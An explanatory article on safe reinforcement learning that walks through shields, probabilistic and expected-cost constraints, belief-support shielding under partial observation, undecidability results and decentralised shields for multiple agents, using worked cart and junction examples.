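# Which safety guarantees survive partial observation and multiple agents

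## What does a safety guarantee promise, and under what assumptions?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and some information about its surroundings, and over many attempts learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it has seen to an action or to probabilities over actions. It learns by trying actions without fully knowing what they will do, and for a drone or a chemical plant, some of those actions are unacceptable even once. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that tries to rule out such actions, or at least to bound how often they happen, and its strongest results are theorems.

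Safety guarantees fall into a few main families. A shield lets an agent take only actions proved safe in a model of the environment. Constrained methods limit the average penalty an agent may accumulate. Safe exploration restricts what an agent tries while it is still learning. Barrier functions, which come from control engineering, keep a numerical safety margin from going negative. A rather different result gives conditions under which an agent will let a person switch it off. Researchers proved most of the founding results for one agent that sees the whole state of the world, chooses from a short list of actions and runs for a limited time, and few machines outside the laboratory meet those conditions.

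All of these guarantees are conditional. For example, "the robot will not hit a shelf" can only be proved in a longer form: if the floor and the motors behave as the model describes, and if the robot always knows its exact position, then the probability that it enters a cell marked "shelf" over the next 1,000 steps is at most 0.001. This version includes a model, an information assumption, a set of bad states, a horizon (the number of steps the guarantee covers) and a strength (here, the 0.001 bound). Changing any of the five produces a different claim, which may be false.

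A safety guarantee depends mostly on the accuracy of the model behind it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a camera system correctly classified the object in front of it. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not stop the agent from entering it.

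Guaranteeing that an agent never reaches a bad state requires a less detailed model than guaranteeing that it rarely does. For the first guarantee, an engineer needs only a list of the transitions that can happen, without their probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that the guarantee holds even if the list includes transitions that never occur, but the proof no longer applies if a possible transition is missing. To guarantee that failure happens at most once in a thousand runs, the engineer also needs the probabilities, and usually has to estimate them from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with a set of plausible values and guards against the worst of them. The resulting guarantee holds with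 a stated confidence in the learned model. For example, an engineer might have 99% confidence that the chance of a violation is at most 1%.

When a guarantee takes effect also matters. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only once training has converged, and many popular methods aim only for the latter. Even a proof that covers training may not cover the implementation that runs on a robot. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far each successive policy can exceed its safety limit, then run their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the version on the robots does not meet some of the theory's assumptions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these experiments,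 though they are still evidence that the method works.

### Four models of the world

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, a single agent sees the state of the world at each step, meaning everything about the world that matters for what happens next. The agent then picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. An MDP is written as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R): a set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward R(s, a, s′).

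A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives only an observation, which may be incomplete, noisy or ambiguous, instead of the true state. It adds to the tuple a set of observations Z and a function O(z | s), the probability of observing z when the true state is s. Many states may produce the same observation, so a good policy generally has to use the whole history of observations and actions.

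A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has n cooperating agents. Agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and observations Zᵢ, and chooses actions based only on its own history. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) moves the state from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and all agents share one reward R(s, a). If agents can send messages, the model has to include sending as an action and receiving as an observation.

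In a Markov game, every agent sees the state, but each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ rather than a shared one, so one agent's gain can be another's loss. The game is defined by the tuple (S, A₁, …, Aₙ, P, R₁, …, Rₙ). If each agent sees only its own observations, the game becomes a partially observable stochastic game. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all agents have the same reward.

### Four strengths of promise

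Defining safety requires adding a set B of bad states, or a cost c(s, a) for each step, to these tuples. A run is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A guarantee about runs can have at least four levels of strength.

| Promise | In symbols | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| No run fails | sₜ ∉ B for every t, in every run the model allows | hard guarantee |
| Failure has probability zero | Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t) = 0 | almost-sure safety |
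| Failure is rare within H steps | Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t ≤ H) ≤ ε | chance constraint |
| Average cost stays under a limit | E[sum of c(sₜ, aₜ) for t = 0 to H] ≤ d | expected-cost constraint |

In a finite model, the hard guarantee and almost-sure safety are equivalent. A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the failure has positive probability too. The two guarantees differ when noise is continuous, because an event with probability zero, such as a gust of exactly 7 metres per second, can still happen. They also differ when the rule requires something good to happen eventually. A robot that retries a sticky door, with a 50% chance of success each time, gets through with probability one, although it could still fail on every try. Game theorists distinguish the two as "sure" and "almost-sure" winning, the terms used in *Equivalence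 of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012).

The difference between a chance constraint and an expected-cost constraint matters more in practice. Suppose a delivery robot makes runs of 100 steps. A collision costs 1 and ends the run, the limit on average cost per run is 0.05, and the engineers also want a collision probability of at most ε = 0.01. A policy that collides in 4% of runs has an average cost of 0.04, which meets the cost limit. But its collision probability is four times what the chance constraint allows, so it also fails the stricter guarantees that collisions have probability zero or never happen.

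An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across runs. Suppose the robot continues after a collision and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it is jammed against a shelf. A policy that jams for 40 steps in one run out of 1,000 has the same average cost of 0.04, but its collision probability is only 0.001.

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever visiting a bad state is at most the expected number of visits. If each bad visit has a cost of 1 and later costs are not discounted, an engineer can therefore set d equal to ε, and any policy that meets the cost limit will also meet the chance constraint. But the cost limit is stricter than the chance constraint. A limit of 0.01 would reject the robot that jams once in 1,000 runs, although it collides in only a tenth as many runs as the engineers allowed.

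When ruling out failure entirely is too much to ask, a guarantee can instead limit its probability, but checking each action separately may not enforce that limit. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which action B carries a 10% risk of failure, action A carries none, and the total risk allowed within four steps is 10%. Suppose a shield checks before each action whether the risk from that point on can stay within 10%. B passes every time, because the agent could always play A afterwards. Yet an agent that plays B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. A shield can account for risks already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

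Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive, even with a perfect model and one agent that sees everything. The hard guarantee does not have this conflict. Their counterexample amounts to a fair coin that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, under a rule that failure may have probability at most 0.5. An agent that takes the fatal action only in the left room obeys the rule, and so does an agent that takes it only in the right room. A shield that interferes with neither agent must allow both fatal actions, so it also allows an agent that takes the fatal action in both rooms and fails with certainty.

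Allowing no risk can lower an agent's reward. In a simulated parcel delivery by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell, and the shield limited the risk over 20 steps. With no risk allowed, the drone flew around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. A tolerance of 3% or 5% let the drone fly between the buildings, and the agents then learned faster than with no shield. These figures come from one small grid world, so they do not carry over to other tasks.

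### The original shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave the construction on which later shields build. For a finite system whose state the shield can see, it is a repeated elimination:

1. Remove every bad state.
2. Remove every state in which each available action leads, or could lead, to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
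4. In each state that remains, permit exactly the actions that are certain to end in another remaining state.

The guarantee holds because every remaining state has at least one permitted action (otherwise step 2 would have removed it), and every permitted action leads to a remaining state. An agent that starts in a remaining state therefore always stays in one, regardless of what it has learned. Game theorists call the set of remaining states the winning region. Computing it takes time linear in the size of the model's graph.

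A cart rolls along a straight track towards a closed gate. Its state consists of its distance to the gate, in cells, and its speed, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the cart then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The cart crashes if the distance becomes negative.

Step 1 removes the crashes. The next round removes (0, 2), where the cart touches the gate at speed 2. The cart has not crashed yet, but even braking only lowers its speed to 1, so it moves one more cell and the distance becomes −1. Every option ends in a crash. The state (0, 1) remains because the cart can brake to a halt, and (1, 2) remains because it can brake to speed 1 and then to 0. In the following round, only (2, 1), by accelerating, and (2, 2), by holding its speed, can reach (0, 2) in one step. Both have another option, so the elimination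 stops. The shield is then a table of permitted next speeds.

| Distance | Speed now 0 | Speed now 1 | Speed now 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | removed |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

In the entry for distance 2 and speed 1, accelerating leads to (0, 2), which is not a crash. A filter that checked only the next state would allow it, but from there no action could prevent a crash.

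Alshiekh and colleagues handle rules that depend on memory as well as position. They translate a rule from temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "at the next step", into a small automaton that tracks the rule's progress. They then run the elimination on pairs of automaton states and states from a coarse model of the environment, treating the problem as a game against an environment that may do anything the model allows. Their running example, a 100-litre water tank whose valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds, produces a game with 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second can add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

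An engineer can place such a shield in front of the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or behind it, where it replaces unsafe ones. A shield behind the agent has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions. Both arrangements are proven to interfere minimally, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the coarse model could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

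The guarantee holds only if the behaviour fits the coarse model. In the game, any behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent. This is sensible for the proof, since nobody can plan for behaviour they haven't modelled, but it means the theorem doesn't cover a tank that fills faster than the model allows.

The cart also shows how a hard guarantee can be true but useless. Suppose the brakes fail one time in a hundred, leaving the speed unchanged, and the model lists this as possible. Because the brakes could then fail every time, the elimination removes every state in which the cart is moving, and the shield permits only standing still. Yet from distance 10 at speed 1, a cart that keeps braking crashes only if the brakes fail eleven times in a row, which has probability 10⁻²².

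### Changes to the setting and kinds of damage

Four changes break the assumptions under which the cart's shield works. The agent may see only part of the state. Other agents may act in the same world. States and actions may be continuous, so there is no finite list of them to eliminate from. Runs may also be long enough for small risks to add up. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per step is about 1% over 100 steps and about 63% over 10,000 steps.

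Any of these changes can make a guarantee false. Suppose the cart's speedometer sticks at 0. At distance 2 and a true speed of 1, the shield reads the entry for speed 0 and allows acceleration, and the cart arrives at (0, 2). The proof contained no error, but its information assumption is no longer true, so its conclusion no longer holds.

A guarantee can also hold but forbid too much. An engineer might make the cart safe again by permitting only actions that are safe at every speed it could have. At distance 2, only braking is permitted, so a cart that stops two cells from the gate will stay there forever. The shield can permit some of the forbidden actions again if it tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in given everything it has seen and done. For example, a cart that has just braked twice must be at rest, so the shield can rule out higher speeds.

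The remaining kind of damage is computational. A safe policy or shield may exist even though no practical method can find it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no fast general method is known for such problems. It is EXPTIME-complete if it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, which provably rules out a polynomial-time method. All three labels describe the worst case. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true (satisfiability) is NP-hard, but modern solvers still handle very large instances.

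Partial observation alone can make a safety problem undecidable. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows this by comparison with full observation, where a polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever. Under partial observation, finding that probability is undecidable, and so is approximating it. A stricter guarantee, that the agent can stay safe with probability one, is still decidable under partial observation, though the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

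Engineers can often avoid one limitation by accepting another. Finding separate shields for several agents that observe different things is undecidable in general. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an algorithm that always halts but sometimes reports failure when a shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a single agent with partial observation, where computing only some of the safe actions produces a shield that blocks more than it has to.

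## Does a shield still protect an agent that cannot see the whole state?

The cart's shield was a table with a row for each distance and a column for each speed, so a cart that doesn't know its distance has no row to look up. A shield can still protect it by working with the belief support instead of the state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, describe how. Suppose the support is B, the agent takes action a, and it then receives observation z. The new support is

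B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }.

A program called a state estimator lists every state that the action could lead to from any state in the support B, then deletes those that could not have produced the observation. The shield also needs a set W of winning supports. It permits an action only if every possible next observation would lead to a support in W.

If the only rule is to avoid bad states, the elimination from the previous section computes W when applied to supports instead of states. A support counts as bad if it contains any bad state. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an agent can stay safe with probability one exactly when its initial support is not eliminated.

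Suppose the cart observes its speed, but its distance sensor has only three readings: "near" for 0 or 1 cells, "middle" for 2 or 3, and "far" for 4 or more. An engineer switches on the shield while the cart is moving at speed 1 and the sensor reads "middle". The support is {(2, 1), (3, 1)}, and the cart has three options.

| Next speed | Next support, by reading | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "middle": {(2, 0), (3, 0)} | yes |
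| 1 | "near": {(1, 1)}; "middle": {(2, 1)} | yes |
| 2 | "near": {(0, 2), (1, 2)} | no |

Accelerating is safe at distance 3, because the cart arrives at (1, 2) and can still brake. Accelerating at distance 2 leads to (0, 2), where a crash is unavoidable. The current reading doesn't distinguish the two distances, so the shield has to block acceleration at both. If the cart holds speed 1, the next reading reveals its position, but a cart that started at distance 3 will have rolled to distance 2 by then, where it can no longer accelerate safely.

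For the cart, an engineer could get the same shield by permitting only the actions that the original table permits in every state the cart might be in. This works because braking is safe in every winning state, but the same method can fail for other systems. For example, a robot might be walking along a ridge in fog towards a fork where either the left or the right branch ends in a drop. It can't stop or turn back once it reaches the fork. If the robot could see the drop, walking to the fork would be safe in both cases, so a shield built for full observation permits it in both. The engineer's method would therefore let the robot in the fog walk to the fork, where no action is safe in both cases. Elimination on supports prevents this by removing the support that contains both versions of the fork and then blocking the step that leads there.

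### How accurate the model has to be

A belief support records which states are possible but not how likely they are. That is enough for a hard guarantee, because any possible dangerous run breaks the guarantee, however unlikely it is. Junges and colleagues prove that if an agent can win from one belief, it can win from every belief with the same support.

The drawback is that the shield can't use the probabilities even when the engineer knows them. It blocks acceleration for a cart that is 99.9% likely to be at distance 3, just as it does for one that is equally likely to be at 2 or 3.

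The rule determines how accurate the list of transitions must be. Carr and colleagues' result that extra transitions do no harm applies to rules that only forbid bad states. Extra transitions can only add states to the support, and an action that is safe for a set of states is also safe for any subset of it.

If a rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model must have exactly the right transitions. Suppose a model of a building includes a door that opens on some attempts, but someone has welded the real door shut. If that door is a room's only exit, the room still counts as winning in the model, because a robot that keeps pushing will get out with probability one. The shield therefore lets the robot into the room, where it avoids collisions but can't get out to reach its goal.

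Even with a perfect model, the shield can't make an agent head for the goal. Carr and colleagues' theorem on reaching goals requires the policy to be fair, meaning that if it keeps returning to the same situation, it keeps trying every permitted action there. A policy that always gives each permitted action some fixed positive probability is fair. The theorem doesn't limit how many steps the agent may take to reach the goal.

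A missing transition is worse than an extra one, because it can make the safety guarantee false. Suppose the rail at distance 4 is sometimes wet, so that a cart holding speed 1 there can slide two cells instead of one, and the model omits this. The cart approaches at speed 1, and the reading changes from "far" to "middle". In the model, the cart moves one cell at a time, so it must now be at distance 3. The support is therefore {(3, 1)}, and the shield permits acceleration. But the cart has slid to distance 2, and accelerating takes it to (0, 2). The sensor reads "near", as the model predicts. The shield then makes the cart brake to speed 1, and the cart hits the gate.

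No reading contradicted the model before the crash. If the model had included the slide, the support would have been {(2, 1), (3, 1)} and the shield would have blocked acceleration. With full observation, omitting the slide would have been harmless here, because the shield would have detected the cart at distance 2 and looked up the correct row. Under partial observation, the shield relies on a stored support, so a transition missing from the model can cause a failure several steps later.

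The list of possible observations has to be right too, since the theorems of Carr and colleagues allow the model to differ from the real system only in its transitions and rewards. This is a serious problem when a neural network interprets camera images, because it may occasionally mistake almost any state for another. If an engineer leaves out the rare mistakes, the guarantee no longer holds, but including them all produces a shield that can hardly rule out any state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, accept that the support-based shield is sound but argue that it may be too conservative to use.

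Their alternative reintroduces probabilities. They assume the engineer knows how the system moves, and use labelled data to estimate how often each state produces each observation. Each estimate is an interval, so the shield tracks a range of beliefs. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in that range.

The numbers from their two-state example can be applied to the cart. Suppose the probability that the cart is at distance 3 is between 40% and 60%, and it takes another reading before it moves. This reading occurs 70–90% of the time at distance 3 and 20–40% of the time at distance 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of being at distance 3 is now

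(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and the highest is about 87%. A shield that requires 50% would permit acceleration, while one that requires 60% would block it. A support-based shield would block it after any number of such readings, because distance 2 always remains possible.

Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee is weaker because it covers a limited number of steps, tolerates some risk, and holds only with a stated confidence in the data. Their sound method also doesn't scale to their largest models. A faster version based on sampling does, but it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

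### How hard the shield is to compute

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty supports, but the actual number depends heavily on how many states produce the same observation. In the test environments of Junges and colleagues, a maze called Obstacle with 37 states and 4 observations has about 1.1 billion supports, and a larger version with 65 states has 2.9 × 10¹⁷. A pursuit game called Evade has 4,232 states but only about 110 million supports, because it has 2,202 observations.

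The agent may also need a very large memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with roughly the following puzzle. An agent starts on one of four circular tracks, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 cells. It doesn't know which track it is on, and all 17 cells look the same. At each step it presses one of four numbered buttons, one for each track, or an exit button. Pressing the current track's button is fatal in the track's last cell, and pressing the exit button is fatal in every other cell.

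After j steps, the agent can safely press the number of any track whose length doesn't divide j. At step 210, the smallest number divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it must be in the last cell of its track. Any numbered button might kill it, so only the exit button is safe. The agent therefore has to count to 210. With the first ten primes, the tracks have only 129 cells in total, but the agent has to count to about 6.5 billion.

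The puzzle also shows that a hard guarantee can require a lot of effort to cover events that practically never happen. At each step before the exit, the agent has a 50% chance of returning to the start. With four tracks, it reaches step 210 about once in 10⁶³ attempts, but a hard guarantee still has to cover that run.

Deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability one remains EXPTIME-complete if the agent must also reach a goal. The problem is decidable because there are finitely many supports, the sets of states the agent could be in. Whether an agent can keep its probability of failure below a given bound over an unlimited horizon is undecidable, because the answer depends on exact probabilities and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

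*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) recounts a strong form of the impossibility result. Even if an agent is guaranteed either to have a plan that succeeds at least 99% of the time or to have no plan that succeeds more than 1% of the time, no algorithm can always determine which is true. This holds even when the agent receives no useful observations and the plan is just a list of actions. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, because the agent can then have only finitely many histories.

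Some kinds of rules also require more information than the belief support contains. Chatterjee and Chmelík give an example in which the agent must keep its long-run average reward at the maximum. A policy with finite memory can do this with probability one, but no policy that remembers only the belief support can.

For rules about bad states and goals, Junges and colleagues avoid examining every support by looking for simple winning policies. They illustrate this with a maze in which three passages lead down from a corridor along the top. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and there are traps at the bottom of the other two. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so the three passages look identical halfway down. From an outer passage, it has to go up, along the corridor and then down the middle passage. A policy that uses only the current observation can't do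 this, because the agent has to move differently in places that look the same.

Their method uses a satisfiability solver to search for a policy that needs no memory, and finds one that wins from the top corners of the maze. It then adds "follow that policy" as a single new action and searches again. This time it finds a plan for the outer passages, which is to go up and then follow the earlier policy. Each round adds more winning supports. If the method stops before finding all of them, the shield blocks some safe actions but still permits no unsafe ones.

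On a laptop, this method finished each of the twelve test instances within 15 minutes, and took 30 seconds for the larger Obstacle maze. A standard model checker that worked directly on the supports finished only three of the twelve. These environments were much easier than the worst case.

### What shields do for learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested these shields with deep reinforcement learning in six grid worlds. Besides Obstacle and Evade, they used Refuel, where a rover has unreliable position and battery readings; Avoid, where an agent passes patrolling robots; Intercept, where an agent has to catch a robot before the robot escapes; and Rocks, where an agent has to tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones. The models had 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took 2 to 167 seconds to compute.

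The experiments compared agents trained with and without a shield, some of which also received the belief support as an extra input. The violation counts for the REINFORCE algorithm cover 5,000 episodes and are averaged over the six worlds. An episode could contain at most one violation.

| Training set-up | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
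| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The agent broke the safety rule in about 63% of training episodes without a shield and in none with one. The theorem predicts the shielded result, since the researchers computed the shields from models of the same grid worlds. The result shows that the implementation works but doesn't test what happens when a model is wrong.

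Knowing the belief support was not enough to keep an agent safe. Carr and colleagues found that agents with only the state estimator still took unsafe actions, though they don't report separate violation counts for these agents. In one Obstacle run, the support included positions from which moving south was valuable and others from which it could lead into a trap. The agent estimated that south was the best move on average, took it, and hit the trap. In another test, an unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would permit. It still got much less reward than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

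The shield also usually helped agents learn. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. These worlds give little reward before the goal, so reaching it by accident helps a lot. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, with a return of about −100 when the best possible was +991. The belief support also sped up learning, though less than the shield did. In Obstacle, a shielded agent learned quickly with the belief support but needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the same thing without it.

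In Evade, the shield made little difference to returns. A random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without it and 8% with it, and the trained agent improved only slightly. One possible reason is that the shield has much less to block in Evade. Junges and colleagues found that about 90% of the supports in this version are winning, compared with about 4% in Obstacle. The collisions the shield prevents are also very unlikely, so they rarely lower an unshielded agent's return.

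A shield can reduce returns. In Refuel, the shield makes the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might run out of fuel, so the rover may need several attempts to cross. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, an unshielded rover earned higher returns by taking the risk of running out of fuel. This advantage faded in longer episodes, where the shielded rover had time to try again.

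The experiments also tested removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. When it was switched off suddenly, violations were common because the agent had never been penalised for the actions the shield had blocked. When the shield was instead applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, the agent received a few penalties and learned to avoid those actions. It then earned about as much reward as an agent with a permanent shield. But the hard guarantee ends as soon as the agent can bypass the shield, and the five remaining violations show that the agent had not fully learned to replace it. Phasing out a shield makes sense when the bad states are harmful but tolerable.

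### Splitting a large environment

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) try to handle larger environments by dividing the model into pieces, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a shield for each one. Each piece also includes the states just outside it that the agent can enter in one step, and the agent's run through the piece ends when it enters one of them. At runtime, the method divides the belief support among the pieces. If the agent could be in either of two quadrants, it may take only the actions that both shields permit.

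The paper reports shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, but its state counts show a smaller gain. In Intercept, the single shield worked for a model with 9,690 states but timed out after about 28 hours on one with 49,235. The divided version solved this larger model, which has about five times as many states, in 77 minutes. The gain was about fourfold in Refuel and less than twofold in Obstacle. No ratio is available for the largest Evade grid because the full model was too big for its states to be counted within the time limit.

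In these experiments, agents with divided shields never broke the safety rule. They reached the goal in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent reached the goal in 95% of runs.

The method assumes that the pieces together cover every state and that the transition list is correct. The piecewise estimators must also jointly produce the same support as an estimator for the whole model. In the experiments, Carr and colleagues chose the pieces by hand, using the symmetry of the grids. Their theorem covers only avoiding bad states. They also give a procedure that directs the agent from piece to piece toward a goal, but they do not prove that the agent always reaches it.

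The theorem guarantees that no permitted run enters a bad state, but not that the agent always has a permitted action. Suppose an engineer divides the cart's track between distances 1 and 2. From (2, 1), accelerating leads to (0, 2), which lies just outside the far piece. The cart has not crashed there, so the far shield permits the move. The near shield then takes over in a state where every action leads to a crash, so it blocks them all. The method allows the pieces to overlap, which solves this case because a near shield that also covers distance 2 would block the acceleration. In general, the engineer has to check that every support the agent could have when it enters a new piece is winning there.

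## Can several agents stay safe together when each sees something different?

Two carts approach a junction on crossing tracks. At each step, each cart can go or wait, and they crash only if both go. A centralised shield observes the whole state and filters the joint action of all agents, so it blocks (Go, Go) and permits the other three combinations. An engineer can compute this shield with the same elimination that produced the single cart's shield, treating each pair of actions as one action.

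But a centralised shield needs both carts' intended actions as input. Carts that can't communicate need a decentralised shield, which is a set of shields, one per agent, that each use only that agent's observations. Each cart then has its own list of permitted actions. Neither cart knows what the other will pick, so every combination of choices from the two lists must be safe.

| List for cart 1 | List for cart 2 | Joint actions permitted | Safe? |
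|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Wait | Go, Wait | all four | no |
| Go, Wait | Wait | (Go, Wait), (Wait, Wait) | yes |
| Wait | Go, Wait | (Wait, Go), (Wait, Wait) | yes |
| Wait | Wait | (Wait, Wait) | yes |

The carts can't both have "Go" on their lists, so either one cart gets permanent right of way or both have to wait. The best pair of lists permits two joint actions, while the centralised shield permits three. The guarantee still holds and is easy to compute, but the lists forbid more than safety requires.

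A traffic light would help, even though the carts still send no messages. Each cart's list can depend on what that cart observes, so cart 1 could have right of way when the light is green and cart 2 when it is red. This works only if both carts see the same colour. Independent coin tosses can't replace the light, because both coins sometimes come up "Go". The same problem arises again with limits on expected cost.

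### Giving each agent its own list

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2021, using centralised shields that rely on communication. To keep the shields manageable, they also divided the state space into regions, each with its own shield that agents join and leave as they move. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that this saves much effort only if few agents ever interact.

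*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to turn a centralised shield into separate lists. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries adding actions one at a time, keeping each only if every new combination it creates is safe. At the junction, it might start from (Wait, Wait). Adding "Go" for cart 1 creates only (Go, Wait), which is safe. Adding "Go" for cart 2 would then create (Go, Go), so the algorithm rejects it. Cart 1 gets right of way only because the algorithm considered it first.

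Some rules leave agents much less freedom. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. If any agent could choose between that action and another, switching would make the number odd. The only safe lists therefore contain one action each, so the agents have nothing left to learn.

When a shield has memory, each agent also has to update its copy of the shield without knowing what the others did. In an example from the same paper, several agents each control a valve and can see the water flowing through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. An open valve sometimes carries no water by chance, so an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether it is closed, and may not know which state the shield is in. The algorithm rejects any action that would create this kind of ambiguity.

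The 2022 method lets each agent choose its own actions without communicating, but it assumes that all agents see the same safety-relevant information. It does not solve the case where agents observe different things.

### Why no algorithm can always find the lists

Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, studied a general version of the problem. Several processors each run their own program, and together they have to satisfy a rule whatever inputs the environment sends. Even with two processors, it is undecidable whether such programs exist if each processor receives its own inputs and they can't communicate.

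The proof resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The environment asks each agent to recite the steps of a computer program's run in order, and neither agent knows how many steps the other has recited. If both have recited the same number, their latest answers must match. If one is a step ahead, its latest answer must be the program's next step after the other's. An agent never knows which check applies, so the only safe strategy is to recite the real run. In a version for safety rules, reciting a step in which the program halts also counts as a violation. Two agents with unlimited memory can then stay safe if and only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

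A single agent's belief support contains everything it needs to stay safe. With two agents, the first also has to consider what the second might believe, which depends on what the second thinks the first might do, and so on. In general, no finite set of beliefs covers all of these possibilities.

Two observers may each log the events they can see, without recording how their events interleave, for an inspector to compare later. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proves that no algorithm can always determine whether the two logs will contain enough information to tell safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. The question is decidable when there is only one observer.

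The problem becomes decidable if the agents form a pipeline, with information flowing from each one to the next. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) recounts another exception from control engineering, where local controllers called supervisors enforce a rule by disabling events. Whether supervisors can enforce a safety rule is decidable if the system is allowed to get stuck, but undecidable if it must always remain able to finish its task. A shield can't rely on this exception because it has to leave every agent at least one action at every step.

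### Splitting a centralised shield when observations differ

In 2024, Melcer and colleagues extended their approach to agents that see different things. The new method has five steps:

1. Compute a centralised shield, as if one controller saw the whole state and chose every agent's action.
2. For each state, find every way to split the permitted joint actions into separate lists that are safe in all combinations and can't be made longer. The junction has two such splits, one for each cart's right of way.
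3. Choose one split for each state.
4. For each observation an agent can receive, permit only the actions that are on its list in every state that could have produced that observation.
5. If this leaves any list empty, report failure.

The resulting lists are safe because the states considered in step 4 always include the true one. The centralised shield therefore permits any joint action the agents choose from their lists.

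Step 3 is the hard part, because a bad choice can leave an agent with no action it can take. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose between two actions, say "left" and "right". They have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell which state they are in.

| Choice of splits | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always goes left | left in both states | left in the first state, right in the second | agent 2's list is empty |
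| Agent 2 always goes left | left in the first state, right in the second | left in both states | both agents can act |

The first choice fails because agent 2 would have to behave differently in two states that look the same to it. The second works because the agent that has to change its behavior can tell the states apart. If neither agent could tell them apart, no lists would work, since any pair of actions either matches or differs, and so is wrong in one of the two states.

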